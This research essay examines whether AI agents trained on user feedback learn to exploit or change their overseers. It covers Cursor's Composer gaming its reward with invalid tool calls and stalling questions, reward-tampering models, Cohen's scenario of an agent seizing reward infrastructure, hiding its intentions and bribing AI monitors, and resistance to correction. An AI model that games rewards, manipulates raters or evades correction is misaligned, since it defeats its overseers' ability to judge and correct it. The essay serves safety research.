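In continuous training, an agent is trained on the reactions of the people it influences. The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has described two such systems. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the simpler one, Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types. The programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather the data for the next update.

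Jain explains the reward with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Tab should therefore make a suggestion only if $p$ is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which is consistent with it having learned when to show nothing. But $p$ also depends on the programmer, and would rise if programmers became less critical of suggestions.

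The update rule shows why Tab may have no incentive to bring this about. The average reward is $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and Jain gives its gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = E_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the suggestion, $\pi$ the policy and $s$ the situation in which the policy acts, which comes from a distribution $P$. The formula treats $P$ as independent of $\theta$. In a live product it isn't quite independent, because earlier suggestions shape the code and perhaps the habits of the person who writes it. If $s$ includes those habits and $P_\theta$ depends on the model, the full gradient has a further term:

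$$E\big[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(s)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

This term measures what the model gains by moving programmers and their code into situations where its suggestions do well. Jain's update leaves it out. So a path runs from a suggestion to later feedback, but the update doesn't trace it. (The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated. It also takes account of the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and make more suggestions, so credit reaches at least slightly beyond a single suggestion.)

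Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all of the model's weights, checks the new version on a set of evaluations and releases it. This cycle takes about five hours. In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

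Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor originally threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward function. Both exploits took advantage of how Cursor scored Composer, and neither involved making users easier to satisfy.

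Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want to get things done and will complain. This is a good argument about exploitation, since a user whose edits never appear still wants them, and the company's monitoring picked up the fall in editing. It is weaker for changes in the overseer, because a user who has come to expect less is less likely to complain. Fewer dissatisfied follow-ups could mean better code or less demanding users, and an edit may stay in the code because nobody checked it.

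*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people could become less careful without anyone intending it. Agents repeatedly ask users for permission, and users who approve request after request stop reading closely. A tired overseer may then accept an explanation because it is fluent. If developers count such approvals as successes, retraining will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users would then check the agent's work even less closely, making their next approvals a worse guide to its quality.

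Mitchell and colleagues cite research on overreliance and loss of skill for the first half of this loop, but present the retraining half as a possibility. The loop also combines exploiting reviewers with changing them. Reviewers can tire simply from the amount of work, in which case training exploits fatigue that is already there. Training would teach the agent to tire them only if updates credited exhausting behaviour with the easier approvals that followed. Planting known errors in an agent's output, one of the paper's remedies, could help measure the problem. If approval rises while reviewers catch fewer planted errors, at least part of the rise comes from a change in the reviewers.

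### Memory and the choice between versions

An agent with memory across sessions can affect its later feedback without changing the user. Suppose it records on Monday that a user dislikes criticism, then leaves criticism out on Tuesday and gets a higher rating. The user's standards haven't changed, but the agent has used its notes to exploit the user. Memory could also help an agent change a user gradually, because each conversation can build on the last. Training credits Monday's note with Tuesday's rating if both fall within one training episode, but not if developers train on single sessions and treat the stored notes as given.

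Memory can also create a misleading correlation. Suppose that, in the invented example, a user with lowered standards rates everything 0.2 higher. If the agent treats each user consistently, most users who receive standards-lowering answers will already have been affected by them. They will rate those answers 0.8 rather than 0.6, while unaffected users rate candid answers 0.7. A reward model fitted to all these ratings, with no information about who gave them, would score the standards-lowering answers above the candid ones, even though nothing has credited a later rating to an earlier action. The same kind of correlation misled Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma. Developers could avoid it by comparing several answers for the same user at the same time.

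Developers can compare model versions without showing them to users. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests of ten model versions. They propose using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that would do worse. Selecting versions this way can favour a bubbly tone, but it doesn't reward a version for changing users, because its answers to the fixed prompts never reach them.

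In a live test, each version has its own group of users and collects their reactions for as long as the test runs. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, describes several cases where effects kept growing. YouTube tested more varied recommendations for over four months and found that the rise in daily viewers grew over time. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

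The length of a test matters in the same way as the number of later ratings in the three-answer example. A short test would lead designers to pick the flattering version, and a long one could lead them to pick the version that lowers standards if they judged it by ratings alone. Companies still have good reasons to run long tests, since some harms to users take months to appear and short tests can miss changes that people would welcome. Samsun Knight imagines an algorithm that tries early hip-hop on disco and funk fans in 1978. Listeners need to hear the new sound several times before they enjoy it, but the test ends before then and the algorithm stops promoting the music.

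### How agents differ from recommenders

The number of people who give feedback varies more among agents than among recommenders. A large recommender learns from millions of users, and Tab handles a comparable volume of requests. A group of paid annotators may be so small that a change in a few of them noticeably shifts the data. With millions of users, a change in one person hardly matters, but training can detect a weak effect that a behaviour has on all of them. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A relatively small group, one company's engineers, would then work with the agent every day and supply most of its feedback.

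Recommenders and everyday assistants both interact repeatedly with the same people. A coding agent may interact with its user more than a news site does with a reader, since it works on the same project for weeks and often waits for the user's approval.

An agent can also do more in each interaction than a recommender, which mostly chooses and orders items that other people made. It can write an argument for one particular person, answer their objections, decide which facts to report and alter the files they will later inspect. This gives it more ways to exploit an overseer or to change one. It also makes it harder for training to find the behaviours that would change a user over months, because they are a small part of an enormous range of possible behaviours.

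Many recommenders are retrained frequently, but so far few language models are. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers used fixed data sets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months. Williams and colleagues expect training on user reactions to spread, because the reactions are free to collect, fit companies' goal of satisfying customers and help to personalise answers. They note that recommenders came to be trained this way under similar incentives.

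Fast retraining does not by itself reward slow influence. Cursor tries to train each version of Composer on that version's own interactions, and usually gets the user's reaction within an hour. If a user's standards slip over three months, the sessions that lowered them will have left the training data long before the user gives more generous ratings. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will give feedback every few hours or less often, on a whole outcome instead of a single edit. Each reaction would then reward a longer stretch of behaviour, though still hours rather than months.

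Finally, the people an agent affects may not be the people who rate it, because its ratings may all come from paid annotators, whereas a recommender's clicks come from its users. The agents most like recommenders are therefore those that learn from the people they serve, as Tab and Composer do. Cursor's published accounts have so far described only exploitation, even in these two agents.

### Have real recommenders changed their users?

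The comparison with recommenders would be stronger if studies had shown that real recommenders change what people want. The designers built this change into the simulated news site of 2020. In field experiments, researchers have to detect it among real users, where lasting changes in behaviour can have other causes.

The best recent evidence comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political views. For instance, it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.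 The switch had no significant effect on which party they supported or how warmly they felt towards each side.

Switching the algorithm off did not produce the reverse effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed. Earlier studies that switched an algorithm off and found no political effect may therefore have missed changes that had already happened. The follows are a case of ADS, since they affect what users see and react to next.

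Other experiments have found small effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) moved hostile political posts up or down in users' feeds on X. According to Northeastern University, this made feelings towards the opposing party about two points cooler or warmer on a 100-point scale. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a later six-month experiment on three platforms, which tested ranking algorithms meant to reduce hostility. It reports an effect of 0.03 standard deviations and calls it small. Both experiments measured political feelings, which may be harder to change than tastes in videos.

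Studies of what people watch have a different problem, because a recommender can change someone's viewing without changing their tastes. For *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), researchers at Netflix made some kinds of programme more prominent for five weeks, with about a million users in each of eight groups. This design can measure how prominence affects viewing, but cannot by itself show that anyone came to like different programmes.

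Even an effect that outlasts an experiment may not be a change in users' tastes. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues argue that many users already had a taste for celebrity videos and did not acquire it from the clips. On their account, the recommender had shown these users too few such videos to detect this taste. The campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender then changed its selection.

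Users may also adapt to the algorithm while their tastes stay the same. Someone who enjoys a silly song might skip it to avoid getting more like it. Cen and Ilyas (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to test for such behaviour in the laboratory. They note that platforms cannot easily separate a user's opinion of the content from the user's understanding of the algorithm. The same problem applies to agents, whose users may learn to give a thumbs-down to get a second attempt.

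Together, the experiments give good evidence that a feed can change some users' views and habits within weeks, and much weaker evidence that recommenders change underlying preferences. They do not show that training taught any recommender to cause such changes. Gauthier and colleagues varied which feed people saw, and their results would look the same if X's algorithm had promoted conservative posts only because those posts got more immediate clicks. To test whether a recommender had learned to change people because it gained from the change, researchers would have to vary the training itself. They could reward one recommender for later engagement and another only for the immediate click, then compare their effects on users at equal accuracy. Krueger and colleagues made this kind of comparison in simulation by adding and removing an outer loop.

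## The argument that influence on overseers is a general failure mode

Several researchers argue that the incentive to influence whoever gives the feedback extends beyond recommenders. Krueger and colleagues expected it wherever training uses human feedback. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that agents built to maximise reward will often have a reason to interfere with the process that produces it, and that this will become more common as agents become more capable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that common ways of fitting AI to people's preferences can reward it for changing those preferences. Williams, Carroll and colleagues applied the same concern to language models that learn from users' reactions.

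Their claims combine into an argument with six premises:

1. An agent's feedback comes from a process in the world, such as a person who reads an answer and rates it.
2. The agent can affect that process.
3. Some ways of affecting it raise the measured feedback more cheaply than doing the task well.
4. Training finds these ways.
5. A more capable agent has more of them available.
6. The resulting errors are hard to correct, because correction depends on the same overseer.

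If all six hold, developers should expect this failure from any agent that learns from feedback, unless they design against it.

### Two paths from an action to a reward

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives. The observed reward comes from an implemented reward function, usually a computer program, which developers may have trained on human judgements. Its parameters at time $t$ are $\Theta_t$, so in state $S_t$ the agent receives

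$$R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta_t)$$

If a person rates the agent directly, $\Theta_t$ can stand for that person's standards.

The usual theory keeps $\Theta$ fixed. Here it changes from step to step, with probabilities

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$$

where $\Theta_*$ is the intended reward function and $A_t$ the agent's action. The action therefore affects how the next state will score. Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's undesirable influence on how people train or update its reward function.

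They analyse the problem with causal influence diagrams. In such a diagram a square stands for a decision of the agent, a diamond for a reward and a circle for anything else that matters. A solid arrow from one item to another means that the first can affect the second. An event can be a means to reward only if it lies on a chain of arrows that leads from a decision to a reward. An ordinary task has chains like this one:

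$$A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

The agent acts, its action changes the world, and the reward function scores the new state. If the reward function can change too, there is a second chain:

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

The agent now gains by changing how states are scored. Users want it to take the path through $S_2$, because they benefit from a better state of the world and rarely from a different way of scoring it. But the agent maximises the total reward, and both paths contribute to that.

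Everitt and colleagues demonstrate feedback tampering in a small simulated world. The agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. It should collect only diamonds, but its initial reward function pays for rocks instead. Two squares hold the reward parameters, and stepping on them flips the parameters between −1 and +1. Another square represents the user, and a visit there sets both parameters correctly, to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The reward at each step is

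$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

An agent that maximises this reward sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would receive a reward of 3, while the intended reward would be 1 − 2 = −1.

An agent can also tamper with the information that reaches the reward function. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car discovers a fault in its GPS receiver and uses the fault to appear to have arrived. An agent that hides a mistake from its overseer does something similar. It exploits the overseer without changing them.

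An arrow in these diagrams means only that one thing may depend on another, so a missing path rules out an incentive but the presence of a path does not prove one. For instance, an agent gains nothing from tampering if its reward function already gives the maximum in every state. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have tampering as an instrumental goal, that is, as a means to reward.

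Designers could avoid the problem if they could give an agent its goal directly, without any feedback. Michael Cohen, who studies how advanced agents would behave, says in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that he has seen no convincing way to turn a sentence such as "make the world better" into a rule for choosing actions, though he does not call it impossible. Language models do act on written instructions, but developers teach them to do this partly by training on ratings, so what an instruction makes the model do still depends on a feedback process.

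A more practical reply is to prevent the agent from influencing the process that produces its feedback. Freezing a reward model does this for one training run. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable. Isolation is harder still with human overseers, because they have to see an agent's work to rate it, so the agent can always affect them to some degree. How much the agent gains from this depends on how their ratings respond.

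### When a changed person gives better ratings

Carroll and colleagues' dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has a separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state $\theta$ of the person, which makes it possible to calculate this gain. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the set $\Theta$ of cognitive states has only one member.

One way to choose which reward function judges an action is to use whichever the person has at the time:

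$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$H$ is the number of steps. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective, and argue that recommenders that use reinforcement learning implicitly maximise it, because each click reflects what the user wants when they click.

Two steps are enough to show how this objective can favour changing a person. Suppose an agent writes software for a manager, who rates it at the end of each of two weeks. The manager starts out strict. In each week the agent either works carefully or spends its effort arguing that careful testing is a waste of time. If it argues in the first week, the manager is lenient in the second. The ratings, on a scale of 0 to 10, are invented:

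| | Agent works carefully | Agent argues against testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict manager** | 5 | 3 |
| **Lenient manager** | 9 | 6 |

Careful work in both weeks earns 5 + 5 = 10. Arguing in the first week and working carefully in the second earns 3 + 9 = 12, the highest total available. Arguing in both weeks earns 9, and arguing only in the second earns 8. The careful work in the second week is no better than it would have been without the earlier arguing. It earns 9 instead of 5 only because it is judged by different standards.

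The manager would reject this plan under either set of standards. Under the strict standards, the plan scores 3 + 5 = 8 over the two weeks, while careful work throughout scores 10. Under the lenient standards, the plan scores 6 + 9 = 15, while careful work throughout scores 18. Carroll and colleagues note that the real-time objective can rank a plan like this above a policy that every version of the person would consider best.

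The result depends on the numbers. Changing the manager costs 2 points in the first week and gains 4 in the second. If the agent's argument works only with probability $q$, the expected total is

$$3 + 9q + 5(1-q) = 8 + 4q$$

This is more than 10 only if $q > 1/2$. People are often stubborn, and an attempt to change them can backfire, so an agent may do better by simply doing its work. This is the strongest objection to the premise that influence is easier than the task. It does not refute the premise, which requires only that influence be worthwhile with some overseers on some tasks. But researchers cannot determine from the formal model how often that is true, and would have to measure the effort and gains involved with real overseers. The result also depends on whether training credits the first week's argument with the second week's rating, which it would not do if its horizon were short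 enough.

### Good arguments change people too

Both versions of the manager agree about which policy is better, but Carroll and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them at first and assigns the first one a reward of −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns +100 to every later one. The total reward becomes positive at the third step, which gives the system an incentive to influence him if the interaction lasts that long. The original Bob would never want to see this material, even if he came to believe it, while the changed Bob always would. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by both of his reward functions.

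Most people will side with the original Bob because they think the system manipulated him into becoming the later one. But the same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves every later one. Carroll and colleagues warn that a new story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, so we may not be able to tell from the formal structure which influence is legitimate.

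A serious objection to calling influence on overseers a failure is that some AI systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, exist largely to change their users. If the manager's tests were a waste of time, the agent's argument would be good advice, and the manager's more generous ratings would reflect a better understanding of the job. Krueger and colleagues accept this point when they exempt changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

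The usual reply is that designers cannot rely on ratings to make this distinction. An honest argument and a misleading one earn the same reward if they have the same effect on later ratings, so training will favor whichever raises those ratings more reliably, honest or not. On this reading, the failure is that training selects influence for its effect on the score, whether or not it gives the person a good reason to change. This claim is narrower than the six premises suggest, since some of the influence that training selects will be harmless or welcome.

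Researchers have tried several ways to distinguish tampering from acceptable influence. Everitt and colleagues have the designers specify the conditions under which they expect the implemented reward function to match the intended one. Tampering means causing one of those conditions to fail. In the grid world, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the reward parameters. A condition for human overseers might be that the agent never lies to them. This defines tampering clearly, but the designers must already know which kinds of influence are acceptable.

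Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with inaction. An AI influences a person if the person's cognitive state develops differently from how it would have if the AI had done nothing. This definition covers the piano teacher as much as the conspiracy recommender, so they add a test of which policies are unambiguously desirable. A policy $\pi$ passes if every version of the person values its results at least as highly as those of inaction:

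$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward under $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. In Bob's case, only inaction meets the condition, which protects him from the conspiracy theories. But a child with the same numbers would never get piano lessons, because the version of the child who hates them has a veto.

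Designers might instead judge everything by the standards the person had at the start, but this can entrench harmful standards. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that maximises what its user, Charlie, would have approved of when training began. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the time, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. Developers who try to avoid every change in people are therefore still making a judgement about which changes are good.

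### An agent that investigates its own reward

The premise that training finds ways to influence overseers could mean two things. Training may strengthen a kind of influence that the agent found by chance, as the outer loop did with the small learners of 2020. Or it may produce an agent that works out where its reward comes from and then tries to control the source. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that sufficiently advanced agents would do the second.

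In their thought experiment, the designers have a perfect measure of success. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will learn to improve the world.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The "distal" one is that reward equals the number on the box, and the "proximal" one is that reward equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, but the agent can test which hypothesis is right by placing a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. An agent that wants to maximise its reward now has a reason to control what the camera sees, and improving the world is at best an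 indirect way to do that.

In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen goes through the assumptions behind this argument:

- The agent is at least as good as people are at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the answer is worth the cost.
- It does not start out with a strong bias in favour of the distal hypothesis.
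- It can find a cheap experiment to separate the hypotheses.
- It has some way to take lasting control of its reward.

A sixth assumption is that an advanced agent can outwit less capable people who try to stop it. This leads to his most alarming conclusion, that the agent would protect its reward for longest by taking over the infrastructure on which the reward depends. If it merely taped a number to a camera, someone might switch it off.

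Several of these assumptions could fail. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates the one about rational planning, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. He also thinks the assumption about bias would fail for a program that only plays chess, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves the planet Earth and a computer simulating chess games. But an agent that works with computers and cameras has to represent such things anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

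One of the podcast's hosts suggested showing the agent false readings during training and marking them as wrong. Cohen answered that if the mark comes from a button, the agent can adopt a slightly more complicated proximal hypothesis, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He left open whether many such complications could eventually make the agent ignore proximal hypotheses.

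Human feedback raises the same ambiguity. A manager's high rating could mean that the work is good, that the manager believes it is good, or only that a high number is recorded in a database. An agent that pursued only the recorded number could change the manager's standards, deceive the manager or write the number itself. The argument therefore predicts a broader problem than recommenders pose. It is weaker evidence that agents will specifically try to change people, because an agent with access to the database could change the number without changing the manager's views.

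### Does reward become the agent's goal?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls reward tampering a uniquely rational solution for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. Critics doubt that training will produce such an agent, because they think reward shapes a system during training without becoming its goal. A host of Hear This Idea raised this objection with Cohen, citing Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The host compared training to dog breeding. A breeder who always chooses the puppy that is best at a trick will end up with dogs that do the trick well, even if none of the dogs know they are being selected. Training on ratings might likewise produce an agent that writes good code out of habit, without pursuing high ratings.

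Cohen's first reply concerns agents that must discover their task as they go. Suppose an agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to learn what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, even if nobody calls it reward. Similarly, a chatbot that had learned to seek words like "perfect, that's great" could try to control what its microphone picks up.

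His second reply is that an agent is unlikely to become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. The host raised human evolution as a counterexample, since natural selection favoured reproductive success but most people don't consciously aim at it. Cohen answered that evolution selects slowly and crudely, and that he expects future training algorithms to be much faster at discarding policies that neglect reward.

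The video game reply works well for agents that learn their goals from feedback while they act. It is less convincing for an assistant that never sees its ratings and does not learn during use, because it may need no theory about where the ratings come from. The reply about performance is a prediction about training methods that don't exist yet. It also assumes that people will keep selecting for reward across a range of tasks too wide for task-specific habits to be enough.

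Even if the critics are right, training could produce agents that influence their overseers. The one-parameter agents of Krueger and colleagues had no concept of reward, yet population-based training made many of them cooperate with their future selves. Training could strengthen a habit of lowering people's standards in the same way, if the agent sometimes lowers them and training credits that behavior with the better ratings that follow. Everitt and colleagues do not settle what kind of agent would tamper, and they allow that tampering might not require advanced causal reasoning.

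The dispute matters more for what an agent might do in new circumstances. An agent with a mere habit of influence would mostly repeat methods like those that training rewarded. An agent that wanted high ratings could try a new method when an opportunity arose, perhaps with access it never had during training. Developers who watch only for kinds of influence they have already seen would be better protected against the first agent than the second.

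### What greater capability changes

In the manager example, the agent could expect to gain from influencing the manager only if its argument had more than an even chance of success. A more persuasive agent would have a better chance, and recent experiments suggest that AI is already more persuasive than many skilled people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with laypeople, champion-level debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. In a separate study of charitable giving, participants could donate from a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, 14.7 points more than the canvassers did.

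These experiments are good evidence that AI can influence people, including what they do with their own money, but they are not evidence that training on feedback teaches an agent to influence its overseers. They measured how well AI persuaded people when persuasion was its task. They did not test whether an agent with a different task would use persuasion to improve its ratings, or whether a person it had persuaded would rate its later work more generously. Some of the persuasion may also have been legitimate, since one method considered in the charity study was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

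Greater capability also works against the premise, because an agent that is better at its actual task has less to gain from changing its overseer. Suppose that better software raises the strict manager's rating for careful work from 5 to 8 and the lenient manager's from 9 to the maximum of 10. Careful work in both weeks now earns 8 + 8 = 16. Arguing first earns only 3 + 10 = 13, even if the argument is certain to succeed, so the agent no longer has an incentive to argue.

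The incentive is therefore most likely to persist where an agent gets better at persuading overseers faster than it gets better at satisfying them honestly. This could happen when tasks remain very hard, when goals conflict with what the overseer wants to hear, or when overseers can't recognise good work, because the agent then gains little by improving it.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a more general reason to worry about capability. They study agents that pursue a fixed, outcome-based objective that leaves out some of what people care about. They prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently capable pursuit of such an objective leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. They also find that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.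 The theorem supports the idea that capability can make a tolerable flaw in an objective dangerous, but it concerns flawed objectives in general and does not show that the danger will take the form of influence on overseers.

### Correcting an agent through the people it has changed

Developers usually change a flawed reward only after someone notices bad behaviour. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this typically works, and that most reported cases of agents gaming their objectives have been benign. Influence on overseers could be different because it may affect the people who would have to notice the problem.

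Once the lenient manager no longer cares about testing, they won't complain about the agent's untested code, and training on their new ratings would reinforce the change. Carroll and colleagues call the more general problem reward lock-in, and point out that collecting new preferences may not solve it. If developers ask Bob again after he has become a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories.

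An agent may also have a reason to avoid correction before anyone attempts it. In the grid world of Everitt and colleagues, the faulty reward function pays for rocks until the agent visits the user. One proposed remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has at present, so that it gains nothing from a more generous one later. But if this agent foresees that a new reward function would change its own later behaviour, it will avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. It no longer wants to inflate its reward, but now it wants to protect the mistake. (Everitt and colleagues show that a version which ignores this effect on its later behaviour does visit the user, under assumptions about what the reward function can affect.)

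*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a more deliberate form of resistance. An agent that expected to gain control of its reward would have a reason to keep itself running until then and to hide its intentions from operators who might intervene. The critics' objection applies fully to this kind of resistance because it depends on the agent wanting reward, whereas lock-in through a changed overseer does not depend on what the agent wants.

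The best objection to the premise about correction is that real agents rarely have just one overseer. OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering version of GPT-4o, and Cursor corrected the tricks that Composer had learned. In both cases, someone who could still recognise the fault was able to act. But both were cases of exploitation, and they are weak evidence of how well a company would detect a slow change in its users' standards, especially if its own staff used the same agent every day.

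Developers might use other AI systems as an independent check. Cohen argues on Hear This Idea that this would fail if the overseeing systems also wanted reward. A more advanced agent could offer them maximal reward forever in return for staying out of its way, and they would have no reason to refuse. His conclusion depends on all the assumptions of his original argument, and it does not apply to a simple program that checks a proof or runs a set of tests, because such a program does not seek reward.

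When no program can check an agent's work, correcting the agent depends on people whose standards it has not already changed. A company can easily find such people while its agent is new, but it would be much harder in a profession where nearly everyone had learned the job with the agent's help.

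## Whether short training horizons remove the incentive

In the manager example, an agent gained from arguing against testing only if training credited the first week's argument with the second week's rating. Many training methods never credit an action with feedback from a later episode, so they cannot favour the action for making the overseer more generous by then. A sceptic can therefore accept that people are easy to influence, that influence would raise ratings and that agents are becoming more persuasive, and still deny that training will teach an agent to change its overseers.

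### What the policy gradient leaves out

Policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE directly adjust a policy to raise reward. Suppose an assistant has $K$ conversations with one user, each of which is an episode. In conversation $k$ the assistant observes $s_k$, gives an answer $a_k$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ and receives a rating $R_k$. The rating depends on the answer and on the user's current standards, which earlier answers may have changed.

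Developers who wanted the highest total rating over all the conversations would follow this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\Big] = E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k) \sum_{j=k}^{K} R_j\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the change in the parameters that makes the answer $a_k$ more likely, and the sum of the ratings that follow the answer sets the size of that change. An answer that lowered the user's standards in the first conversation is therefore also credited with the ratings in all later conversations.

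Training that treats each conversation separately uses a shorter formula:

$$E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\, R_k\Big]$$

The second conversation's rating still counts, but it multiplies only the gradient for the second answer. With two conversations, the formulas differ by one term:

$$E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1)\, R_2\big]$$

This term, written here for a single pair of conversations, is the incentive to give up some reward now to make the overseer more generous later. Cursor's update for Tab leaves it out. An update without this term includes the immediate loss of reward but not the later gain. In the three-answer example, lowering a user's standards earned 0.6 at first, against 0.7 for candour, so short-horizon training would make the assistant less likely to try it again.

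Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, wrote that most algorithms in use converge at least roughly to optimising the reward within each episode, and that in most cases it is relatively clear that they do not optimise across episodes. He was commenting on Wei Dai's 2019 essay about question-answering systems, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*.

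### The daily dilemma

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether an AI might behave well in training as a means to gaining power later. He imagines an agent that each day can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, where each day is one episode. Over 100 days, constant cooperation earns 990 and constant defection earns 100. Carlsmith thinks ordinary policy gradients will not find the better arrangement, even though the same network collects all the rewards. The agents that Krueger and colleagues trained with REINFORCE did learn to defect in a similar game.

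Carlsmith was not entirely sure why. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether its predecessor cooperated, and training reinforces an action in proportion to how far the reward exceeded expectations. A day that follows cooperation then brings much more reward than expected, which might reinforce whatever policy leads to such days.

For a simple policy gradient it doesn't, and the calculation is short. Let a single parameter $\theta$ set the probability $p$ of defecting, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ for defecting and $-p$ for cooperating. After a day of cooperation, defecting earns 11 and cooperating earns 10, so the expected update to $\theta$ is

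$$p(1-p)\times 11 \;-\; (1-p)\,p \times 10 \;=\; p(1-p)$$

After a day of defection, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0:

$$p(1-p)\times 1 \;-\; (1-p)\,p \times 0 \;=\; p(1-p)$$

On average, both updates push equally hard towards defection, because the inherited 10 reinforces whichever action the agent takes and these pushes cancel. For the same reason, subtracting an expected reward from every payoff doesn't change the average update. An individual update can still favour cooperation, since an agent that cooperates on a good day gets a large push towards cooperating again, but this is noise.

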